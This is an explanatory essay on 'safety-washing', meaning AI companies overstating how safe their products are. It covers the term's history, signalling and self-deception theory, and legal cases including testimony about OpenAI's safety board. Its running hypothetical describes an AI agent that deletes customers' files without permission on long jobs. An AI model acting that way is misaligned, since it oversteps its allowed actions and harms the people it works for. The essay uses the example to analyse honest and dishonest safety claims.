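# Safety-washing in AI: what it is, and how it differs from sincere safety work that fails

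## AI safety as a label, and where the word safety-washing came from

Safety-washing is the practice of presenting AI work, products or companies as safer, or more useful for safety, than they are. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", an older word for misleading claims about a company's effect on the environment. Critics have used it against companies, research papers, test scores and government summits. They disagree on whether the person making the claim has to know that it is misleading. The term is also spelled "safetywashing" and "safety washing".

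### Safety work, capabilities work and the value of a safe name

Safety work is research, engineering or policy work meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Capabilities work makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on risk. Methods for detecting dangerous behaviour hidden inside a model are clearly safety work because, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out, they do nothing for the model's ability to write code. A lot of other work is harder to classify. Companies commonly fine-tune their models (train them further) to satisfy users' preferences, which makes the models less likely to produce toxic language, a standard measure of safety. But users also prefer clever assistants, so the same training makes the models better at reasoning, planning and coding. A company can publicize this training as a safety improvement without mentioning the gain in capabilities,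 or the reverse.

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and each has published a safety framework, a policy stating which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework date from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 2024. The companies set thresholds of ability, mainly in bioweapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control, at which they say they will withhold or restrict a model. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) stresses that the companies write these thresholds themselves, run their own tests, judge their own compliance and revise the text when they choose. Other firms have followed, and the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes frameworks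 from Amazon, Cohere, NAVER and G42.

A reputation for safety is valuable to both companies and researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had recruited thousands of people and that many came because of some responsible practice it was known for. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, but rivals can check. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reports that he asks these recruits to give their reasons to the companies whose offers they declined. Investors also care about safety. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls it central to Anthropic's brand and counts damage to business customers' trust among the risks of owning the stock. Researchers gain standing, since AI safety is now a recognisable discipline. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues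 that where people draw the boundary of a discipline affects who counts as an expert and who gets a hearing in politics.

People also use the label loosely. According to a 2021 doctoral thesis, "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the same writer describes a researcher who said more recently, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier that person might have said the reverse. Two people can both truthfully say they work on safety and mean quite different work, so some accusations of safety-washing will turn out to be disagreements about what "safety" covers.

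### Butterflies, towels and the "safest path"

The written history of the term starts with Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing*, posted on 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The word may be older. A commenter, jacquesthibs, later recalled hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018 and thought it was well known in that community. Scholl replied that a search of LessWrong and Google before publication had not turned up much. Jacquesthibs suggested that most of the conversations had been on Twitter and maybe Slack. Neither of them produced an early example, so the 2018 date rests on one person's memory. That memory is plausible, since anyone who knows the word "greenwashing" could easily come up with "safetywashing".

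Scholl opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that show it off. The figures appear to come from a book hostile to Chevron, and Scholl admits in a footnote that the claim might itself be misleading. A milder example follows, the signs in hotel bathrooms that discourage guests from having their towels washed. Scholl guesses that these signs do slightly more good than harm, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care about water.

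In the post that launched the term "safetywashing", Scholl concedes that greenwashing can help the environment a little and can be sincere. The hotels and Chevron have in common only that cost seems to drive their concern. Scholl suspects that hotels would care less about wasted water if utilities were cheaper, and that Chevron would care less about the El Segundo Blue butterfly if environmental regulation cost it less. Scholl says the most central cases involve deception, but never settles whether a sincere hotelier with a useful sign is greenwashing. The same gap carries over to AI, because Scholl introduces "safetywashing" by analogy and doesn't define it separately.

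The post's one AI example is a new company that planned to train transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to use every API (an interface through which one program operates another) in the world. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl reconstructs the reasoning, the project would help with alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want of them) because it would collect feedback about people's preferences and make it easier for AI systems to act in the physical world, which people often want. The second reason is too broad, since by that standard nearly any useful new ability is a gain in alignment. Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but had spoken to nobody at the company and knew only the text on its website. The example therefore shows a weak argument for a safety claim, but contains no evidence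 about whether the company's staff believed the claim.

Scholl expected safety-washing to become more common because, as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to portray their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were.

In the comments, the discussion of safety-washing turned from companies to research papers. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, recommended "X-Risk Sheets", a questionnaire that asks authors who claim their paper reduces existential risk to set out their reasoning and evidence. A commenter called Bird Concept, who had spent about two years building a forecasting platform for questions about AI, expected the sheets to make things worse. Bird Concept argued that almost any AI paper helps with existential risk in some corner case, so authors with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something. An employee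 of Hendrycks replied that vague talk is easier to exploit than a form, because critics can attack a specific argument once it is written down. The same employee saw "a clear trend" of authors describing papers mostly about capabilities as papers about safety. But the employee shared some of the worry about requiring the sheets at every conference, and wanted them only for papers that already claimed to be about safety or sought safety money.

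Another commenter, MathiasKB, applied the word to their own career. MathiasKB had left a well-paid job to become a trainee working on AI policy in the European Parliament, and now saw the move as an attempt to do something that looked like contributing to AI safety, with at best a strained story about how it would help. Most people MathiasKB met in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes. In this account, people doing the work mainly mislead themselves rather than customers.

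Lizka Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* followed on 13 January 2023. Vaintrob had drafted it before noticing Scholl's piece, which fits Scholl's view that the word was a fairly natural riff. Vaintrob defines safety-washing as misleading people about whether a product or practice is safe, or about how high a company ranks safety among its priorities. These are separate matters, since a company could sell a harmless product while exaggerating how much it cares about safety, or care a great deal about safety and still sell something dangerous. Vaintrob says a company might safety-wash by choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient, using "safety" to mean other attractive qualities such as freedom from bias, showing off a safety team that has little power, or dismissing worries about AI risk as crazy. Like Scholl's piece, the definition leaves unclear whether safety-washing has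 to be deliberate, because a person can mislead others without trying to.

### Papers, summits and test scores

In LessWrong's review of posts from 2022, the user habryka reported having used the term at least once every week or two over the previous year. By then it had also reached the research literature. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* includes it in a chapter on organisational accidents, alongside the Challenger space shuttle and Chernobyl, and defines it as "overstating or misrepresenting one's commitment to safety" through exaggerated claims about safety procedures, technical methods and evaluations. An organisation can do this by publicising its dedication to safety while hardly any of its researchers work on projects that improve safety, or by presenting a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety. For instance, a company might advertise a method that improves a model's reasoning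 as one that improves its adherence to human values, arguing that humans prefer correct reasoning.

An overstated safety commitment is like Chevron's butterfly preserve. A capability gain relabelled as safety is harder to judge, because the method may do everything the company says it does. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* holds that safety research has to improve safety relative to general capabilities. It says organisations should measure both, but most rely on gut feeling and appeals to authority. Someone who had never heard of this standard could fail it without meaning to mislead anyone.

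On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted political leaders and technology companies at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety. Three weeks later, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology described the direction of the talks as "safety washing" in an opinion piece, AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Dobbe was criticizing alignment work itself and the governments that took it seriously, whereas Scholl had worried that companies would pass off ordinary products as alignment work.

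Part of that complaint is that talk of existential risk from future systems draws attention away from harms and rights violations that researchers have already documented. The other part comes from safety engineering, which developed around hazards such as nuclear power and aviation. Dobbe argues that techniques like learning from human feedback make a model's output more acceptable and reliable, but that more reliable software is not necessarily safer, because harm arises from how software interacts with people, other systems and its surroundings. And when software becomes so flexible and complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do, nobody can certify that it is safe. Dobbe concludes that a "safe frontier model" is an oxymoron, and that certifying such models would only help companies shield them from scrutiny. Dobbe compares this with the case of the Peanut Corporation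 of America, in which nine people died after the chief executive had staff retest peanuts contaminated with salmonella until a test came back negative.

Dobbe names no AI company that has retested a model in this way, and says only that it would be no surprise. The dismissal of loss of control as science fiction is also less convincing now. In 2026 the interviewer in Morningstar's discussion of Anthropic remarked that hardly a week went by without news of an AI model going rogue. But the engineering argument does not depend on that dismissal, and it leads to a disagreement over who is safety-washing. A company that moved its safety budget from extinction risk to bias in hiring software would look worse to Vaintrob, who lists such substitutions among safety-washing tactics, and probably better to Dobbe.

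In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) applied the term to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They use the word for misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advancements, and they argue that this is easy when scores on a safety benchmark rise along with general ability. A developer can then train a larger model and accurately report a higher score on the safety benchmark.

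*how the ai safety community can counter safety washing*, an unfinished draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the AI Action Summit held in Paris in February 2025. France had dropped safety from the event's name, and the closing statement gave it a single paragraph, under the phrase "Trust and Safety". The draft treats the word order as significant, because a company that has won people's trust can sell them a product whether or not it is safe. That seems weak evidence, since the phrase was already standard in the internet industry. The draft argues more convincingly that AI safety has enough standing to make governments and companies feel obliged to pay it lip service, but not enough to make them do more. Its complaint that Paris hardly mentioned catastrophic risk is nearly the opposite of Dobbe's, which was that Bletchley dwelt on it. One commenter turned the charge on the safety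 community, writing that a significant contingent of its members make excuses for the big AI companies because they profit from them.

*Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, presents the term as new in its abstract. It uses the term to mean that current evaluation methods systematically overestimate how safe language models are, describes five mechanisms behind this, and proposes a "Safety Washing Index" for auditors. Bloggers kept using the older sense of the term, though. The GreaterWrong copy of Scholl's *Safetywashing* lists later posts that link to it, most recently "Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad" from March 2026.

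Over four years, people have applied the term "safety-washing" to a start-up, a research paper, a summit, a test score and finally testing as a whole. Its meaning has also changed. The start-up was accused over words it chose for its own website, but in the ICML paper's sense, a model can be safety-washed even if everyone involved reported honest results from tests they had reason to trust.

### One announcement, four versions

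Suppose a company releases a new AI agent, a model that carries out jobs on its customers' computers, and announces that it is "our safest yet", meaning that it does less serious damage when customers use it than the previous model did. This announcement could have come about in any of four ways.

The company's own tests may show that, on long jobs, the new model deletes files without permission more often than the old model does. The executives may read the results and make the announcement anyway, because a large customer is about to choose a supplier.

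Or the company has convinced itself that its announcement is true, even though the model has the same fault and the tests show it. Somebody suggests that the tests that went badly were unrealistic, which is partly true, but nobody asks the same about the tests that went well. After a few weeks, everyone who has to approve the announcement believes it.

The company could also test carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. It tests long jobs and hires outsiders to look for reasons to hold the model back. But the fault appears only with a type of customer software that none of the testers had and that nobody had good reason to try. Once customers start using the model, it still deletes files more often than its predecessor.

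In the last version, the work helps both safety and sales, as the company intended from the start. The engineers have trained the model to stop and ask before it deletes anything. It destroys fewer files than the old model, so customers buy more of it.

| Version | Is the claim true? | Does the company believe it? | How did the company reach its view? | What happens to customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
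| Knows better | No | No | It read its tests correctly | They trust the model too far and lose more files |
| Talked itself into it | No | Yes | It discounted only the unwelcome tests | They trust the model too far and lose more files |
| Careful and wrong | No | Yes | It took reasonable care | They trust the model too far and lose more files |
| Helps both safety and sales | Yes | Yes | It took reasonable care | They lose fewer files |

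Four companies that all want to sell a model can use the same three words in their announcements. The first knows its claim is false. The second has talked itself into believing a false claim by treating the evidence carelessly. The third has treated the evidence carefully but is still wrong. The fourth has been just as careful, its claim is true, and its work helps both safety and sales. A customer who sees only the announcements can't tell the companies apart, and the three false claims do the same damage to customers' files.

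## Deliberate safety-washing: lying, misleading and indifference to the truth

Deliberate signalling means making a safety claim to gain a benefit while knowing that the claim is misleading, or not caring whether it is true. The plainest case is a lie, as when a company calls its model "our safest yet" while knowing that its tests show otherwise. A company can also signal deliberately without lying, and philosophers have explained in some detail how lying differs from misleading and from indifference to the truth.

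### Lying, misleading and bullshit

*Lying and Deception* sets out the standard philosophical definition, which is that you lie if you say something you believe to be false and intend to deceive someone by it. Several philosophers now argue that lying doesn't require an intent to deceive. A frightened witness may tell a court "I saw nothing" without expecting anyone to believe it, and most people would still call that a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) surveys this dispute and others, such as whether a lie has to be false. The executives are lying however these disputes are settled, because they believe the announcement is false, it is false, and they want customers to believe it.

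The company could instead say, "Our new model beat all its predecessors on our safety tests." This could be true because nearly all of those tests use short jobs, on which the new model does better, raising its average score. A customer who wants the model for long jobs would still come away with a false belief, because the announcement leaves out the deleted files. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether deceiving people requires giving them false beliefs or can also mean keeping them from true ones. If keeping people from true beliefs counts, a company that makes no claim about long jobs and quietly drops those results from its published report is also deceiving its customers.

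Many people think that misleading someone is morally better than lying to them. Bernard Williams and Jennifer Saul have argued that this preference rests on a mistake, and Holger Baumann's *Gibt es einen moralisch relevanten Unterschied zwischen Lügen und Irreführen?* (2015) tries to answer them. A customer who loses files after trusting a company's safety announcement loses the same files whether the company lied or misled them. But misleading is much harder to prove, because an accuser who checks the announcement word by word will find no false statement.

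"Bullshit" became a philosophical term with Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005). Frankfurt starts from the older word "humbug", which the philosopher Max Black had defined, in a passage Prospect quotes, as "deceptive misrepresentation, short of lying, especially by pretentious word or deed". Frankfurt imagines a Fourth of July speaker who goes on about the divinely guided Founding Fathers. The speaker wants only to come across as a patriot, not to change anyone's beliefs about American history. Liars have to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, but Frankfurt describes bullshitters as wanting to give a certain impression of themselves and not caring whether what they say is true.

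In the "safest yet" case, the bullshitter might be a publicist who includes the phrase because the last three announcements had it and customers seemed to like it. The publicist has never asked to see a test result. If the engineers happen to have fixed the deletions, the announcement is true but still bullshit.

In what companies publish, misleading statements and bullshit are probably more common than lies. Nobody seems to have counted, so this is an inference from how companies work. To lie, a person must know the truth and say the opposite, but in a large company the engineers know about the problems and the communications staff write the announcement. If the writers don't ask the engineers anything, they produce bullshit, and if they ask only for good news, they produce statements that are true but misleading. Lawyers usually read the text too, and they are much more likely to object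 to a false number than to a flattering adjective. "Safest" also has no agreed measure, so a company that looks hard enough can nearly always find a test on which its newest model is ahead, and it has little reason to lie when a true claim sells just as well.

### When a safety gesture means something

Companies also signal through actions, such as setting up review boards or paying for outside research. A review board can't be true or false, so definitions of lying don't help much here. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of signaling is more useful. He introduced it to explain how a degree can help a job applicant even if the applicant learned nothing useful while earning it.

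Suppose half of all AI companies are careful and half are careless, and customers can't tell which is which. A contract is worth $10 million to a customer if the supplier is careful and $2 million if it is careless. Customers pay what they expect the contract to be worth, so a company they believe is careful earns $8 million more per contract than one they believe is careless. Each company can make a safety gesture, and customers assume that any company that doesn't is careless.

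Suppose first that the gesture is expensive. The company lets outsiders test its model for three months and publishes whatever they find. This costs a careful company 3, mostly in staff time. It costs a careless company 12, because it has to delay the release to fix the faults the outsiders find. The careful company earns 10 − 3 = 7 with the gesture and 2 without it, so it makes the gesture. The careless company would earn 10 − 12 = −2 with the gesture and 2 without it, so it doesn't. Only careful companies submit to the tests, so customers are right to trust the ones that do. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. With these numbers, one exists whenever the gesture costs careful companies less than 8 and careless companies more than 8.

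Suppose that instead of running the tests, companies can publish a page of safety principles, which costs any company 1. If every company publishes one, customers learn nothing from it and pay the average value, 6. Each company earns 6 − 1 = 5 and would earn only 2 if it took its page down, so none does. This is a pooling equilibrium, and it can hold as long as the page costs each company less than 4, the difference between 6 and 2. Every company would be better off if none had published a page, because customers would still pay 6.

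When the cost of an outside test falls in a middle range, some careless companies take it and others don't. Suppose a shorter test costs a careful company 3 and a careless one 6. With these numbers, a third of the careless companies take it. If there are three careful and three careless companies, all three careful ones and one careless one take the test. A customer who chooses a tested company then has a three-in-four chance of getting a careful supplier, and pays 8 on those odds. A careless company that takes the test is left with 8 − 6 = 2, the same as it would have earned by staying out.

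The page of principles can mislead even if every statement on it is true. It might read, "We test every model before release, and forty of our staff work on safety," and be accurate at every company that publishes it. Customers who know that every company has such a page aren't fooled, and the 6 they pay is right on average. But some customers will read the page the way they would read the three-month test, and pay 10. That mistake is easy to make, particularly if only careful companies published such pages a few years earlier. When the supplier turns out to be careless, the customer has paid 10 for something worth 2, and the company has earned 9 from the page.

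The model also gives some support to Scholl's 2022 prediction that safety-washing would spread as alignment attracted money and attention. Suppose customers start valuing a careful supplier at 20 instead of 10. The three-month test still costs a careless company 12, but passing for careful is now worth 18, so half of the careless companies will take the test. The same test that used to separate careful companies from careless ones perfectly is now unreliable.

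Real companies don't fall into two fixed types, and a careless company may not know it is careless and may publish its principles sincerely. So an easy gesture that every company makes is no evidence that any of them meant to deceive.

An internal review board greatly constrains a careless company if it can stop any release. If the chief executive can skip the board, it constrains the company about as little as a page of principles does. Outsiders can't tell which kind of board a company has just by seeing that it has one.

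### What would prove intent

The best proof that a company meant to mislead would be a dated internal document showing that the person who made the claim already knew it was false. A damning test report may not be enough if the executive who made the claim never read it. Testimony can show that the executive knew, but witnesses forget, and some hold grudges or work for competitors. Hiding a known result also suggests intent, since people don't usually hide what they think is harmless. But companies have other reasons for secrecy, and they sometimes lose records.

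In November 2024, Cruise, the self-driving car unit of General Motors, admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. One of its robotaxis had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, just after another vehicle struck her, and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise failed to disclose key details to the federal road safety regulator (Claims Journal, 2024). In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that it had charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to certain terms.

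Cruise left the dragging out of its report, but its employees later provided video of it, according to ArcaMax. Without the admission, that video would have been decent evidence that the report was merely sloppy. The case is also an example of misleading by omission, which fits the guess that companies seldom need to lie outright.

Tesla lost a much larger case without admitting any such intent. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a jury awarded $243 million in August 2025 over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and that a federal judge upheld the verdict the following February. The plaintiffs' lawyers criticised the system's design, starting with its name, which many people have long considered highly misleading, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242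 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). They also hired a forensic expert who recovered crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case* reports that Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there. The award included $200 million in punitive damages, but gross negligence can be enough for those in Florida, so the award doesn't establish that Tesla chose the name to deceive drivers or hid the data on purpose.

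Juries can decide whether a company intended to deceive when a case raises that question. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions about data privacy, hate speech and other matters (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*), though those were not claims about AI safety. Deliberate deception remains an allegation in the 2026 consumer-protection suits against OpenAI, which include California's and the eight covered in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety* (Nagle, 2026).

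### The testimony about OpenAI's safety board

The best documented case at a frontier AI company comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk sued in 2024, accusing them of betraying the organisation's nonprofit mission. Part of the testimony in the spring of 2026 concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release.

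On 6 May 2026 the jury watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said no. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports this as testimony that Altman lied. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, at first writes only that Altman "incorrectly" told her so. Murati's answer supports only this weaker claim, because she could know that the lawyers had given no such clearance but could only infer what Altman believed.

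Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who voted to fire Altman in November 2023, testified by video the same day. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Toner said that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo that month without a review by the safety board, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. She also said that Altman had not given them "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. Another former director, Natasha McCauley, testified to "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them.

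The two accounts of the review don't obviously agree. According to a secondhand summary on TokenFeed, Murati checked with OpenAI's general counsel, Jason Kwon, and made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. If that is right, either Murati and Toner were talking about different models or one of them is mistaken about what happened. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, about the strongest version of the allegation, that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But according to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer was assuming Molo's facts, so his answer isn't evidence that they are true.

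Several of the people involved also had reasons to make Altman look bad. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports OpenAI's argument that his suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. Murati now runs a rival company, and Toner lost her board seat when Altman returned. These motives don't make their testimony false, and they gave it under oath. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's suit later in May. Since the suit was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, the verdict doesn't establish whether Altman lied about the review.

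Altman made the disputed statements to a colleague and to the directors, so they are not public safety claims like "our safest yet". They still matter to the public, because outsiders who were reassured by the safety board were relying on OpenAI to use it. Whether the statement to Murati was deliberate depends largely on what Altman and the lawyers had said to each other beforehand. If they had told him that the model needed a review, he lied to her. If he never asked them and said whatever would get the model released, the statement was bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. And if someone in the legal department had said something vague, he may have taken it as the answer he wanted.

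## Self-deception and motivated reasoning

If an executive takes a vague statement from the lawyers as the answer he wanted and passes that answer on, he isn't lying, because he believes it, but he may be deceiving himself. Self-deception means coming to hold a welcome false belief through motivated handling of the evidence. In *Self-Deception*, Van Leeuwen (2013) gives the example of a businesswoman who maintains that things are picking up, and even takes out a loan, although her firm shows signs of failing. She could reach the right answer from facts she is aware of at some level, but a motive leads her to the opposite one. Motivated reasoning is the broader term for letting the conclusion one wants shape how one weighs the evidence, and it includes cases where that conclusion happens to be true.

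### Whether self-deceivers have to intend it

Philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on ordinary deception, in which one person knows the truth and deliberately gets another to believe the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that follow if both are the same person. Self-deceivers would have to believe and disbelieve a claim at the same time. They would also have to carry out a plan to fool themselves without noticing it, since a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it.

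Some philosophers, called intentionalists, hold that self-deception is intentional and explain it by dividing the self-deceiver. One way is to divide her over time. For example, an official destroys the records of her illegal dealings and writes false diary entries, knowing that she will probably forget doing so. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads the diary and sincerely believes she is innocent. This is coherent, but few people deceive themselves so laboriously. Other intentionalists divide the mind into a part that deceives and a part that is deceived, which raises new puzzles about how minds work.

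Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that self-deceivers need no such plan. Four conditions are enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant evidence in a way that a motive has biased.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way rather than through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence the person has supports the opposite belief better.

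The company that talked itself into calling its agent "our safest yet" meets all four of Mele's conditions. The agent deletes more files than its predecessor, so the claim is false. The staff looked for faults only in the tests that went badly, and this led them to believe the announcement even though the tests taken together pointed the other way. None of this required anyone to plan it. Mele doesn't treat the fourth condition, that the available evidence weighs against the belief, as necessary, because people who gather evidence selectively can end up with evidence that favours their false belief. A company that never tests long jobs would be in that position.

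Mele describes several ways a wish can bias how people handle evidence. An academic whose paper was rejected by a journal decides that the referees misunderstood a complex point, and sees only weeks later that they were right. A student in love with a classmate interprets her refusals as playing hard to get, counting evidence against his hope as evidence for it. Other people turn their attention away from unpleasant facts, or search hard for supporting evidence and miss contrary evidence that is easier to find.

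Critics object that Mele's account leaves out the inner conflict of self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and hurries away when her teacher wants to discuss them. Her behaviour suggests that she knows the truth. Mele replies that a suspicion would explain it just as well. In a later version of his account, the self-deceiver consciously believes there is a significant chance of being wrong.

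Lying, self-deception and indifference to the truth are hard to tell apart from outside, and for safety claims the difference matters a great deal. Suppose an executive always finds a reason not to open the test report. If she knows what is in it, her public assurance is a lie. If she only suspects, she may be deceiving herself, or she may not care whether the assurance is true, which would make it bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. The philosopher Richard Holton adds another possibility, willful ignorance. If she would readily admit that she ignores the report because it threatens a cherished belief, she hasn't deceived herself.

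Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, takes a middle position, arguing that self-deceivers are deceived through things they do intentionally, but not in order to deceive themselves. For example, an engineer may look for any problem with a test that gave an unwelcome result, sincerely believing this is careful work. This account seems to fit companies best, because people there make decisions about evidence all day and can defend each one. It also allows for blame, because the engineer chose which tests to examine. Some critics of AI companies want to go further and define safety-washing by incentives, regardless of anyone's intentions.

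### How a wish finds its evidence

In the 1970s, many psychologists doubted that wishes affect reasoning at all. They argued that people might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions more plausible. Kunda (1990) replied in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* with an account of how wishes could influence conclusions through ordinary thinking.

On Kunda's account, a manager who wants to conclude that a new agent is safe begins by searching her memory for facts and rules that support this conclusion, and remembers last month's good results on short jobs. She may also combine what she knows into a new theory, for instance that a model which follows instructions better will be more careful with files. If she can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, she believes the conclusion and feels that she has been objective, because she doesn't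 notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. Otherwise she has to give the conclusion up, because people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits", as Kunda puts it.

That limit is tighter for some subjects than for others. A manager cannot persuade herself that a server is running when customers are phoning to say it has crashed. But the worst AI accidents that people fear have not happened, so there is no accident rate to check beliefs against. Without one, someone who wants to believe that a model is safe will usually find a respectable argument for it.

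A wish can also change how much proof people demand. Kunda had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease associated, in its advanced stages, with cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little. The difference among men, whom the article didn't threaten, was much smaller and in the opposite direction. When the article described only a modest danger, women were equally convinced whether they consumed a lot of caffeine or little. Mele suggests that the threatened women either looked harder for weaknesses in the article or read it less carefully, and they could have done either without intending to protect a belief.

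Checking bad results more closely than good ones can lead to a wrong conclusion even if every decision to exclude a test is correct. Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests on a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one. By luck, the new model does better on 10 tests and worse on the other 10. Half the tests in each group have a real flaw, such as instructions no customer would give. The team examines only the 10 bad results and throws out the five flawed tests. The new model now wins by 10 to 5. An auditor who reviews the five exclusions will agree with all of them. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to examine the 10 good results just as closely, which would remove another five tests and leave the score tied at 5–5.

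People don't believe everything they would like to, even where the evidence is vague. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Mele and others, is that what they believe depends on how much a mistake would harm them. For example, Josh loves a particular chocolate and wants to believe that no exploited farmers produced it. If he is an ordinary customer, being wrong would do him little harm, and he is easily satisfied. If he works for an organisation that campaigns for fair trade, the same mistake could ruin his credibility, so he checks. Safety staff may be in either position. Testers have a strong reason to look for a fault if colleagues would blame them for missing it, but a reason to stop looking if they would only be blamed for a delay.

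Kunda also reviews experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to others. They generally thought more carefully and showed less bias, but only if they were told they would have to justify themselves before they saw the evidence. So a company that wants an honest reading of its tests should probably tell its testers, before the results come in, that outsiders will question them.

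### Lawsuits and debates

The best-known experiments on how taking a side affects people's beliefs use a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claims $100,000 after a collision with a car. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) randomly assigned 98 business students to be plaintiffs or defendants and gave everyone the same 27 pages of evidence. The students guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and each pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Delay cost both sides money. In the 26 pairs given no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than defendants, and 35% of pairs failed to settle.

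In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap fell to $4,676, and only 4% of these pairs failed to settle. In earlier experiments by the same group, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune.

These students had an obvious stake in the outcome, but a stake could affect what people say without affecting how they interpret the evidence. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture slides, describes an older version of the experiment that addresses this. Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. All of them knew their side by the time they bargained, so if the early group settled less often, knowing their side must have affected how they read the evidence.

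The early group did settle less often. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this version in a computer laboratory, in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, they found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, shifted most of the weight to the hypothesis of no effect. They call the replication successful, which overstates the result. They did not repeat the list of weaknesses, so the evidence for that very large improvement still comes mainly from 49 pairs of students.

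Law students provide stronger evidence. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a classroom exercise in which 391 students argued an insider-trading case before mock Supreme Court justices. Over half of the students assigned to argue for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those assigned to the other side. Most students made their predictions within 40 minutes of learning their role. In two of the semesters, half the students read a reminder to answer as neutral observers, but it had no detectable effect.

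Spamann doubts that motivation explains the bias, because it persists after people have given up their role and with it any reason to favour a side. They may just have built a coherent story out of the arguments they had prepared. If so, someone who spends all year writing the case that a model is safe could come to overrate that case without owning shares in the company or wanting the case to be true.

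*Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) summarises an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read that offers a closer parallel to a company's safety staff. Participants investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their judgments still leaned towards the side they worked for. Outside the laboratory, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports self-serving judgments of fairness among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, though these people had not been randomly assigned to their sides.

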